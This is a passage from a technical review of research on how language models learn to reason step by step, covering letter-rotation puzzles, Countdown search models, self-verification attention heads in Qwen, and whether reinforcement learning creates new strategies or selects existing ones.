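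This inequality is an upper bound on the test error. A larger Δ raises the bound, but that doesn't mean the error has to rise. A program that rotates and shifts letters perfectly, in any order and at any length, has a test error of zero and satisfies the inequality for every value of Δ.

In the cases that matter, the bound doesn't even set a useful limit. Take B = 1 and a training error of zero, and ignore the last term, which becomes small with enough examples. If Δ is 0.1, the test error is at most 0.2. If Δ is 0.5, the error is at most 1, which was certain already. On a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, and the bound puts the error below 2 on a scale that ends at 1. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary for errors between 0 and B, but removing it only brings the limit down to 1.)

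The word problems are a good counterexample to the theorem's intended reading. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used no solution template in both training and testing, so Δ was 1 in their tests too. Their models still solved over 99% of problems at the longest trained length, while the models in the other study failed almost completely at the same Δ.

The proof has another flaw. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model chosen independently of the n examples. Here the model was trained on those examples, so its error on them can be misleadingly low, and the bound would need an extra term to account for this.

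A second theorem, in the appendix, does support the paper's conclusion, stating that the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially as a problem contains more new letters, operations and combinations. But the proof assumes that each new item independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. Exponential decline follows immediately from that assumption, and the experiments were supposed to find out whether novelty has this effect.

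### Goedecke's objections and the larger models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke argued that the puzzle has little to do with what reasoning models do. His first objection is that these models reason in human language. Their written reasoning is full of phrases for doubting a step or proposing another approach, and the letter puzzle has no words for this.

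Goedecke also objects that each instruction in the puzzle fixes the next step, so the model never has to consider several approaches or give up on a bad one. He calls this computation rather than reasoning. Third, he doubts that results from such a small model extend to models with a billion parameters or more. He puts the model's size at about 600,000 parameters, which is more than the smallest configuration has. He adds that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

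The claim that reasoning requires language is the most debatable of these, and Goedecke says some readers disputed it. He argues that every successful reasoning model so far reasons in language, which is a good reason to be careful about extrapolating from a model that doesn't. The point about choice is stronger, though it is a weaker defence of language models than he suggests. If a language model couldn't carry out two familiar instructions in a new combination, that would be a serious weakness even if the task didn't count as reasoning.

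Later versions of the paper address size directly. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same failures. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzle, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct:

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
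| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the query | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the query | 1.09% | 0.22% |

This shows that the failure isn't limited to tiny networks. Pretraining also doesn't protect a model from learning a rigid template, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes models on narrow data.

The test doesn't answer Goedecke's other objections, because the puzzle still has no language and no choices. Even on size, it is less direct than it looks, because fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 3.1 million examples in which the same few combinations recurred. After that, the models' behaviour reflects the fine-tuning data at least as much as whatever they learned in pretraining. The small and large models behave alike, even making the same kind of error, but Zhao and colleagues trained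 that agreement into them by giving both the same narrow data. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed to combine two invented facts but often succeeded when one of the facts was real, which is a reason not to read such a failure as a general inability.

Zhao and colleagues justify the fine-tuning by noting that the pretrained models gave random answers to the puzzle beforehand. One would expect this if nobody had told the models what the two operation symbols mean. A better test of Goedecke's objection would be to explain rotation and shifting in plain English, let the model reason at any length, and then ask for combinations, lengths and orders of operation that the prompt doesn't demonstrate.

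### Why the conclusions differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how varied the training data was. The word-problem model was trained on graphs of many shapes and solutions of every length up to a maximum, so a rule that worked only for one shape or length would have failed constantly in training. The letter model was trained on at most three of four possible combinations, and in the length test on a single length, so a rigid rule could fit all of its training data.

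The tests also differed in how far they were from the training data, in a sense that total variation doesn't capture. The longest word problems had about 50% more operations than the longest in training, but their sentences had the same form, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept the number of tokens similar. These problems extended a quantity that had already varied in training, while Zhao and colleagues changed things that had been constant. Accuracy on the word problems still fell from 99.1% at 15 operations to 76.8% at 23, so Zhao and colleagues' more modest claim, that performance declines away from the training data, holds in both studies.

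The standards for "reasoning" also differ. For Allen-Zhu and colleagues, a model reasons if it solves problems whose templates it can't have memorised, without unnecessary steps. Zhao and colleagues expect a model to apply what it has learned in any combination, length or format. Goedecke requires a choice between approaches. The word-problem model partly meets his standard, because it has to select the next useful quantity from many, but it never has to abandon an attempt. It would very probably fail Zhao and colleagues' standard if someone rewrote its problems in ordinary English. Meeting or failing these standards doesn't show which internal computation a model uses, and Zhao and colleagues infer "pattern matching" from outputs alone.

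The dispute about data is easier to test than the one about words. Suppose the letter puzzle had 20 operations, which makes 400 two-step combinations, and a researcher trained the same small network on 360 of them, with strings of many lengths. Each operation would then follow many different first operations, and a network that ignored the second instruction would make many errors in training. If the network then handled the other 40 combinations, its earlier failure with two operations would have come from narrow data. If it still failed, Zhao and colleagues would have much better evidence for their claim about chain of thought than four combinations can provide.

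## Countdown: one number puzzle, studied in both kinds of model

Goedecke complained that the letter puzzle never requires a model to choose between approaches or give up on a bad one. Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show, requires both. Researchers have studied it in networks trained from scratch and in pretrained models after reinforcement learning.

The player gets a few numbers and a target, and has to make the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the numbers, using each at most once. Some versions require using all of them. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

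With four numbers, the first step combines one of six pairs using one of four operations, which gives 24 options. The second step starts with three numbers and has 12 options, and the third starts with two and has 4. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives 46,080 for five numbers. A player can guess which first steps look promising, but usually has to try several.

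Checking an answer to a Countdown puzzle is much easier than finding one. A short program can evaluate the proposed expression, so researchers can compute rewards for reinforcement learning without human labels, as *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) points out. Another program can generate any number of worked solutions, including ones with mistakes, to train a network from scratch. The puzzle also requires hardly any knowledge beyond arithmetic, and small networks can compete with larger ones. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) lists earlier results on four-number puzzles in which a model with 250 million parameters scored 54.2% and one with 13 billion scored 51.1%. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) treats the length of the reasoning, rather than the size of the model, as the main limit on performance.

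The comparison is still imperfect because the networks trained from scratch mostly learned by imitating written searches, while the pretrained models had to find answers that earned a reward. The puzzles also differ in how many numbers they give and how large the targets are, so accuracies from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### A search learned from written traces

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known from-scratch Countdown model in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. It had 250 million parameters and learned from 500,000 four-number puzzles, each with a solution attempt written by one of 12 solver programs. The programs were variants of depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which advances several lines together. They discarded branches that looked unpromising, using rules of thumb such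 as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. Sometimes they discarded the right branch, and only about 57% of the searches reached the target.

These traces recorded the numbers still available, each operation tried, each return to an earlier position, and each check against the target. A second model with the same design trained on the same puzzles, but only on the correct steps. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the one trained on correct steps solved 25.73%, even though the second model's training data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the first's only about 285,000.

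The first model learned quite a lot without the calculator and exact list of positions that a solver program has. It had to work out for itself what each operation did to the numbers. It made about two arithmetic errors per search and moved to an invalid position only 0.8% of the time. Its overlap with individual solvers ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means visiting exactly the same positions, so it wasn't simply copying one of them.

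But the solvers' searches in the training data already contained the steps of trying an operation, comparing the result with the target and going back, as well as a notation for writing them down. On average, the solvers still did slightly better than the model. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to search when its training text contains searches, but not that it would start searching without them.

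Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether the model could solve puzzles that the solvers it had learned from could not. In one method, they sampled the model's attempts, kept 100,000 successful ones, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the process. Three rounds raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of training puzzles that the original solver had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 solvers could solve.

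The 4% is the better evidence of something new, because one of the other 11 solvers may have solved a puzzle in the first set easily. Even so, a program that tried all 1,152 sequences would have solved every puzzle in both sets. The model found a way around its teachers' rules of thumb, perhaps by mixing them, which is interesting but a much smaller achievement than discovering how to search.

A search uses many more tokens than a clean solution, so a model that writes clean solutions could presumably make several attempts with the tokens needed for one search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compared the two approaches at a range of test-time computing budgets, using models with 17 and 38 million parameters. On the ordinary puzzle, the models trained on direct solutions beat the ones trained on backtracking at every budget. On a deeper version, which gives eight numbers and in effect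 stacks two puzzles, the gap narrowed and sometimes reversed. So even within Countdown, the advantage of writing out mistakes depends on the puzzle's depth and on whether the models are compared at equal computing budgets. This makes the 2024 result a weak basis for general conclusions about training language models.

### Two pretrained models under the same rewards

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. At first, they gave the models no written search traces to learn from. The models sampled four answers per puzzle for 250 training steps. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correctly formatted one earned 0.1.

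Both models started at a similar, low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviours in the models' written reasoning:

- **Verification:** checking a result, as in "Let's verify this result by…".
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that has failed.
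- **Subgoal setting:** aiming for an intermediate number first.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target, for instance by looking for a number that divides it.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted the behaviours. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters as Qwen. The larger Llama showed them more often than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked.

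This is only a correlation. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining text and much else, and any of those differences might explain why one learned faster. So the researchers changed the behaviours directly. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions to 1,200 puzzles using particular behaviours, then briefly fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of those solutions before starting reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. As controls, they primed Llama with empty reasoning, and with meaningless placeholder text as long as the real solutions.

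| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Qwen, none | about 60% |
| Llama, none | about 30% |
| Llama, empty reasoning or placeholder text | about 30–35% |
| Llama, all four behaviours | matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Llama, all four behaviours but only wrong answers | same as with correct solutions |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that Llama learned just as well from solutions that never reached the target, provided they showed the four behaviours. The priming data had to get Llama to make several attempts and notice when one failed, but it didn't have to teach Llama how to solve Countdown. The reward could then reinforce the attempts that worked. Gandhi and colleagues give a similar explanation, arguing that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful answers.

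During reinforcement learning, the Llama model primed with all four behaviours came to use backtracking and verification more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. When the priming data paired either of the latter two with backtracking alone, the model kept using both behaviours in the pair. This pattern probably reflects the puzzle more than reasoning in general, and the researchers expect other tasks to favour other behaviours.

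The search can also disappear. Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours after it was primed with empty reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained on Countdown that wrote only one equation, 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, although the left-hand side equals 504.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether ordinary text could have the same effect as priming with puzzle solutions. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether the text showed the four behaviours, which were rare even there. A larger Qwen model rewrote each document as a question, a train of thought and an answer. The researchers then trained one version of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten documents with the behaviours, and another on the same number of tokens from those without. After the same reinforcement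 learning on Countdown, the first version performed about as well as Qwen and the second improved little.

I think this is the strongest part of the study, because the documents weren't about Countdown and the control documents went through the same rewriting. But the first set wasn't quite ordinary text, because its rewriting instructions explicitly asked for the behaviours.

The result shows that priming is enough to change Llama, but not where Qwen's own habits came from. The two families may also differ in ways that priming doesn't change. For example, some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

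The counts have a weakness too, because they measure wording. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it hit the target. A classifier that looks for explicit checks would find fewer of them, even though the model must still have been checking somehow to stop when it reached the target.

### How one model recognises the right answer

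In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for that check inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards for correct answers and format, using the same open-source code that the comparison of Qwen and Llama used.

Training on this one task made the model's output extremely uniform. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it lists attempts and marks each failure "(not 28)" until it reaches "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)". Because the verdict always comes at a predictable place, the researchers could compare the activations just before "this" with those just before "not".

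"Self-verification" here means only that the model compares the number it just wrote with the target. It doesn't check the arithmetic that produced the number. In the same example, the model's first attempt is 40 − 14 − 20, which it computes as −10 instead of 6. It marks the attempt "(not 28)" and moves on without correcting the error.

Lee and colleagues worked from both ends of the network. Near the output, they trained probes to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and in most layers these were over 90% accurate. They then looked for the neurons that write this information. An MLP of the type Qwen uses adds up fixed vectors, one per neuron:

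$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is neuron j's vector, and $m_j$ is how active that neuron is on the current input. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's success direction and the 50 most similar to its failure direction. The logit lens mapped many of the success vectors to words such as "success" and "correct", and many of the failure vectors to "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese. Most of the readable vectors were in the second half of the layers.

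Switching off the success vectors made the model less likely to write "this", but "this" usually remained its most likely output. Surprisingly, switching off the failure vectors as well had a larger effect, because an idle neuron in this kind of MLP can have slightly negative activity. An idle failure neuron then adds a little of the *opposite* of its vector, which pushes the model towards declaring success.

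The target is in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues expected some attention heads near the input to attend to it when the model has just written a result. They found 33 heads, out of 576, that put at least 10% of their attention on the target after a correct result (an appendix gives the number as 25). All but one were in the first 22 of the 36 layers. They call these previous-token heads, which is confusing because the heads attend to an earlier copy of the current number, not to the token just before it. Such a head could compare the result with the target by itself, because its query matches the key at the target's position when the two numbers are the same. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern in much the same way.

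To connect the heads to the success neurons, they ranked the heads by how strongly each one's output weights would activate those neurons, then switched heads off in that order. In tests on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved, switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make it almost always reject the correct answer and keep generating attempts indefinitely. The activity of most success neurons fell to around zero or below. So the heads attend to the target, their output activates the success neurons, and those neurons promote "this works".

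The count of three heads depends on how the heads are ranked, though. Under other reasonable rankings, disabling the check completely took as many as 17 heads. The sets of heads also differed, although every set included head 14 in layer 17. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found critical components, not a full circuit. Their ranking also ignores interactions between heads and any changes that intervening layers make to a head's output.

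### The same check in the base model and a larger one

To test whether this check existed before reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues gave the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, five worked examples in the trained model's format. This was enough for it to solve puzzles in the same style. Switching off the target-reading heads then disrupted its verdicts almost every time, counting cases where it rejected a correct answer and later accepted it. The three heads in layer 17 had a weaker effect than they did after training. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

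That seems the most natural reading, and because it rests on interventions in both models, the match between them is at the level of components. But the two models are stages of the same model, and the worked examples also gave the base model the layout, the practice of listing attempts and the "(this works)" label. The test shows that the base model can compare a result with the target in this way when prompted, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

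The second check was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 samples, with reasoning traces generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This model learned its reasoning style by imitation, so studying it doesn't directly test what reinforcement learning does to a network.

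For this model, Lee and colleagues adapted the small model's probe instead of training a new one. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the small model's token vectors to the large model's, then applied this map to the probe's direction. They used the resulting direction to find neurons that promote similar words for success and failure.

The interventions were less convincing. The researchers lowered the attention threshold to 5% to allow for the longer prompt, and 552 of the model's 1,920 heads qualified. A smaller set worked better but still contained 351 heads, 18% of the total. Switching these off usually made the model mark a correct answer as wrong and then recover, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." When the researchers switched off only the heads that met the original 10% threshold, the model failed outright in just 0.4% of cases and recovered in another 25%.

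The large model therefore has a readable signal like the small one's, but it can also check answers in other ways, and switching off almost a fifth of the heads in any network could disturb many things besides verification. Narrow training may partly explain the three-head result. Reinforcement learning on a single puzzle in a single format gave the 3-billion-parameter model a more localised check than its base model has, making it more like a toy model in this respect. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same base model with rewards on a mixture of tasks and counting the heads again.

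The larger limitation is that Countdown puts the correct result in the prompt, so checking an answer requires only a comparison. This made the analysis possible, but a proof or a medical diagnosis can't be checked against a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues speculate that a model would represent the verdict similarly in those cases, though they say it is less clear where the information would come from.

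### A signal that doesn't improve the search

If a model carries a signal of whether its reasoning is going well, amplifying that signal might improve its results. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), returned to a network trained from scratch to test this, one with only 3 million parameters. They trained it first on about 7 million random, mostly aimless searches, then on about 808,000 searches by a solver, and it reached 71% accuracy on puzzles with six numbers.

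The puzzle is simple enough that a program can check after every step whether the target can still be made. Suppose the target is 32 and the numbers left are 5, 3 and 4. Adding 5 and 3 gives 8, and multiplying by 4 gives 32. If the first step is instead to multiply 5 by 3, that leaves 15 and 4, which can't make 32. In principle, this check gives the researchers an exact label for each step, which would be very hard to get for the reasoning of a general language model. However, their own example of a dead end is wrong. They say that 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 can't make 425, but 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. If their program made the same mistake, some of the step labels are wrong, but the labels for whether the final answer was correct are not affected.

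Probes could predict whether a search would end in a correct answer. Their scores were clearly above chance early on and rose to about 0.94 by the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the model's activations in the direction of correctness, using three ways of finding that direction and many choices of layer, position and strength. None of these combinations helped consistently. In one of the best cases, the push corrected 5 answers out of 256 and spoiled 4, and in another it corrected 3 and spoiled 7. With samples of this size, a gain of about a percentage point could go undetected, but a large gain would not.

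This need not conflict with the work on Qwen, where adding the probe's direction did change what the model wrote. In one example with the target 46, the altered model reached 52 and wrongly announced that it had found the answer. The researchers offer only a few such examples and treat them as a side experiment. The intervention changed the model's verdict on a number it had already written. To improve the search, the model would have to know a better next step, and a signal that the search is going badly may not contain one.

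### Which questions each kind of model can answer

The networks trained from scratch are the better tool for questions about data. With them, researchers can test whether written mistakes help, what drawbacks they have, and whether the answer changes with a deeper puzzle. Researchers can also label each step exactly and run thousands of interventions with little compute. But researchers can't find out whether ordinary text would lead a model to search, because they put the searches into the training data themselves.

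That question needs pretrained models. The comparison of Qwen and Llama showed that a base model's existing writing habits can determine how much it gains from training with a reward, and the study of Qwen's heads found that parts of the check were present before reinforcement learning began. A network trained from random weights has no pretraining stage to examine. The drawback of using Qwen is that nobody can trace its habits back to particular documents.

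The two kinds of model have been shown to match mainly in behaviour. Both write down attempts, reject most of them and continue. Probes can read information about correctness from both, but in Qwen it is whether the last result equals the target, while in the 3-million-parameter network it is whether the search will succeed. Nwadike and colleagues adjusted the activity of their network's attention heads but did not switch heads off to look for a check like Qwen's.

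The check in the Stream of Search model may work differently, because its traces repeat the target at the start of every position. When the search reaches a target of 18, the trace reads "18,18 equal: Goal Reached", so a head would have to attend only a token or two back, whereas Qwen's heads have to attend to the prompt. One could test whether this matters by training two small networks on the same searches, one with the target repeated throughout and one with the target only in the prompt, and then switching off the heads that attend to the target. If only the second network depended on heads that attend back to the prompt, the layout of the text would be enough to explain that part of Qwen's mechanism without pretraining.

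## Symbol rewriting: does reinforcement learning build new strategies or select old ones

The Countdown studies left open whether reinforcement learning can give a model a strategy it didn't already have. Gandhi and colleagues argued that it can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful answers. Other researchers report that it can combine familiar steps into solutions the base model would almost never produce. The answer affects how developers allocate computing power, because if reinforcement learning only selects existing strategies, new abilities have to come from pretraining.

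### The argument from repeated sampling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another model, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

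This suggests that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more frequent. On AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the reinforcement-trained model could. Comparing models at large k, where each model gets many attempts per problem, can reveal a new ability, because a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k.

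The weakness of pass@k is that it counts a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in AIME, though six problems is a small sample.

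*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k. The trained model still scored well under a stricter measure that also requires sound reasoning. However, another language model judged the soundness, so the measure depends on that model's accuracy. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, where Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern, because those answers have to pass a set of tests.

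Pass@k also can't distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one, however many samples are drawn, so "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. And the average over a benchmark combines gains on some problems with losses on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. Training on a few samples can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one. A model could therefore learn something new and still have a lower pass@k overall.

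The hardest problem is that outsiders rarely know what data a base model was trained on, and better metrics wouldn't solve it. Qwen's developers, whose models are used in much of this research, have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. If a Qwen model uses an elegant trick after reinforcement learning, outsiders can't rule out that it learned the trick from that data. This is the strongest reason to train a model from scratch.

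### A grammar with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a puzzle in which a program can check every step. It has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. No two rules share a string, so a string that matches a rule contracts to exactly one letter.

They trained a 12-layer transformer in two stages. In the first, it learned to continue random chains of expansions and contractions, with one rule applied per line. They call this pretraining, although all the text is synthetic. In the second, the model received a word made by repeatedly expanding a single letter, and had to contract it back to that letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its lines followed on from one another and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether each contraction obeyed the rules.

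An answer could have at most 256 tokens, and this limit set the difficulty levels. At level 1, a solution that applied one rule per line fit. At level 2 it was one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on, so above level 1 the model had to find a shorter way to write the solution. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems at level 1, and the tests went up to level 5.

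It can do this by merging steps. Suppose the grammar lets *dff* contract to *b*, *ae* to *c*, and *bc* to *a*. The word *dffae* can then reach *a* in several ways:

| Method | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| One rule per line | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| Merge two successive rules | dffae → bae → a |
| Merge two independent rules | dffae → bc → a |

In the second row, the model goes from *bae* to *a* without writing *bc*, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. In the third, it contracts *dff* and *ae* at the same time, which they call a parallel contraction. Neither kind appears in the pretraining data, because the program that generated the data applied one rule per line.

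At first, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened the single-rule steps. Macro contractions began to rise around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

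This changes what the model writes, but the comparison may understate the pretrained model's ability. On the harder problems, the token limit rules out applying one rule at a time, the only method the model was trained on. With more room, it might solve some of them that way, so its score of zero doesn't show that it couldn't find a route. The limit doesn't explain all its failures, though, because it also failed six of the 16 problems whose solutions did fit. Its training chains didn't head towards a goal, so contracting towards one was new to it.

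The merges might also be less general than the word "strategy" suggests. In this grammar, *bae* → *a* is always the same string, so the model could memorise it as an extra rule without working out the two contractions inside it.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful answers, as in one of the Stream of Search experiments. Both methods used the same problems and the same check on the final answer. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving. Its advantage was largest on the hardest problems.

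Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, so the number tried doesn't explain how it differed from reinforcement learning, but a large share of its shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. Rejection fine-tuning imitates whole successful answers, including any useless or invalid steps they contain.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and answers below it less likely. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and some feature, such as a particular invalid step, occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, GRPO encourages the feature if the following difference is positive and discourages it if it is negative:

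$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If a group of four answers, the size used here, has two successes, and an invalid step occurs in one success and both failures, the step's frequency in successes minus its frequency in failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. GRPO therefore discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, half of which contain the step. With unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because real training uses small groups and repeats the process many times.

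If all four answers to a problem fail, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. The pretrained model almost never solved a level 3 problem, so nearly every group of answers at that level would have failed at first. The early progress must have come mainly from easier problems and spread to harder ones as the model improved.

### What the first stage has to supply

Because Abdulsalam and colleagues generated the pretraining data themselves, they could change it and repeat the experiment. They varied a weight, ρ, that makes a contraction more likely wherever one is possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, otherwise equally likely, the chance of a contraction is 25% at ρ = 1 and 57% at ρ = 4. The model never reliably developed merged steps after pretraining with a low ρ, but with a higher ρ they appeared earlier and more often.

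However, a higher ρ both adds contractions to the data and makes them more likely to follow one another in a run. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control dataset with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2, but fewer in unbroken runs. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained at ρ = 1. So the model needed to see several contractions in a row, not just more contractions.

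This is the most informative experiment in the study, and it would be very hard to run on a commercial model. The merged steps were new only in a limited sense, because they were absent from the data but the sequences they shorten were present. Without enough of those sequences, the model rarely learned to merge.

### The same effect in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs using gates such as AND, OR and XOR ("exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). For example, B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false is A. A step-by-step solution removes one gate at a time, while a merged step goes directly from A XOR (B XOR B) to A.

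Qwen's pretraining data very probably included Boolean algebra, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary symbols. They taught the model what the symbols mean by fine-tuning it on examples that remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with only 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step, and a program that checked every line found that no success relied on an invalid line.

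The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have memorised fixed strings as it might have in the grammar. It also used one merge that the training problems never required:

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Test circuits where the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
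| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first three all depend on the part in brackets being constant. The fourth relies on a different principle, and the model never used it, so the learned merges generalise only narrowly. This is also some evidence that the arbitrary symbols worked as intended, because the fourth is a textbook law that Qwen might well have applied if it had recognised the gates.

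The experiment doesn't show that the merges were new to Qwen. It compares against a model that had just been fine-tuned to write one gate per line, which may have suppressed shortcuts that the original model would have taken. Reinforcement learning could then have partly reversed the effect of the fine-tuning.

In both the small model and Qwen, rewarding the final answer under a tight length limit led to valid merged steps that had been very rare before. The researchers examined what the models wrote but not their activations, so it is unknown how either network performs two steps at once. They describe the phases of training only for the small model.

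### Gains at the edge of what the base model can do

The grammar rewards shorter solutions, but reinforcement learning can help a model with longer ones too. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Like the backpack problems described earlier, these are generated from graphs of quantities that depend on one another. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so the objection about lucky guesses doesn't apply.

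The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve some of those in 128 attempts, but not reliably. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

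Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 the model's "edge of competence". They argue that the two sides of the dispute had been looking at different parts of the range. In their view, standard mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble material that the base models have seen often, so reinforcement learning can add little at large k. This is plausible, but it is an inference about Qwen and Llama from models trained only on arithmetic puzzles. Outsiders can't check it because they can't measure how much of each benchmark's material the pretraining data covered.

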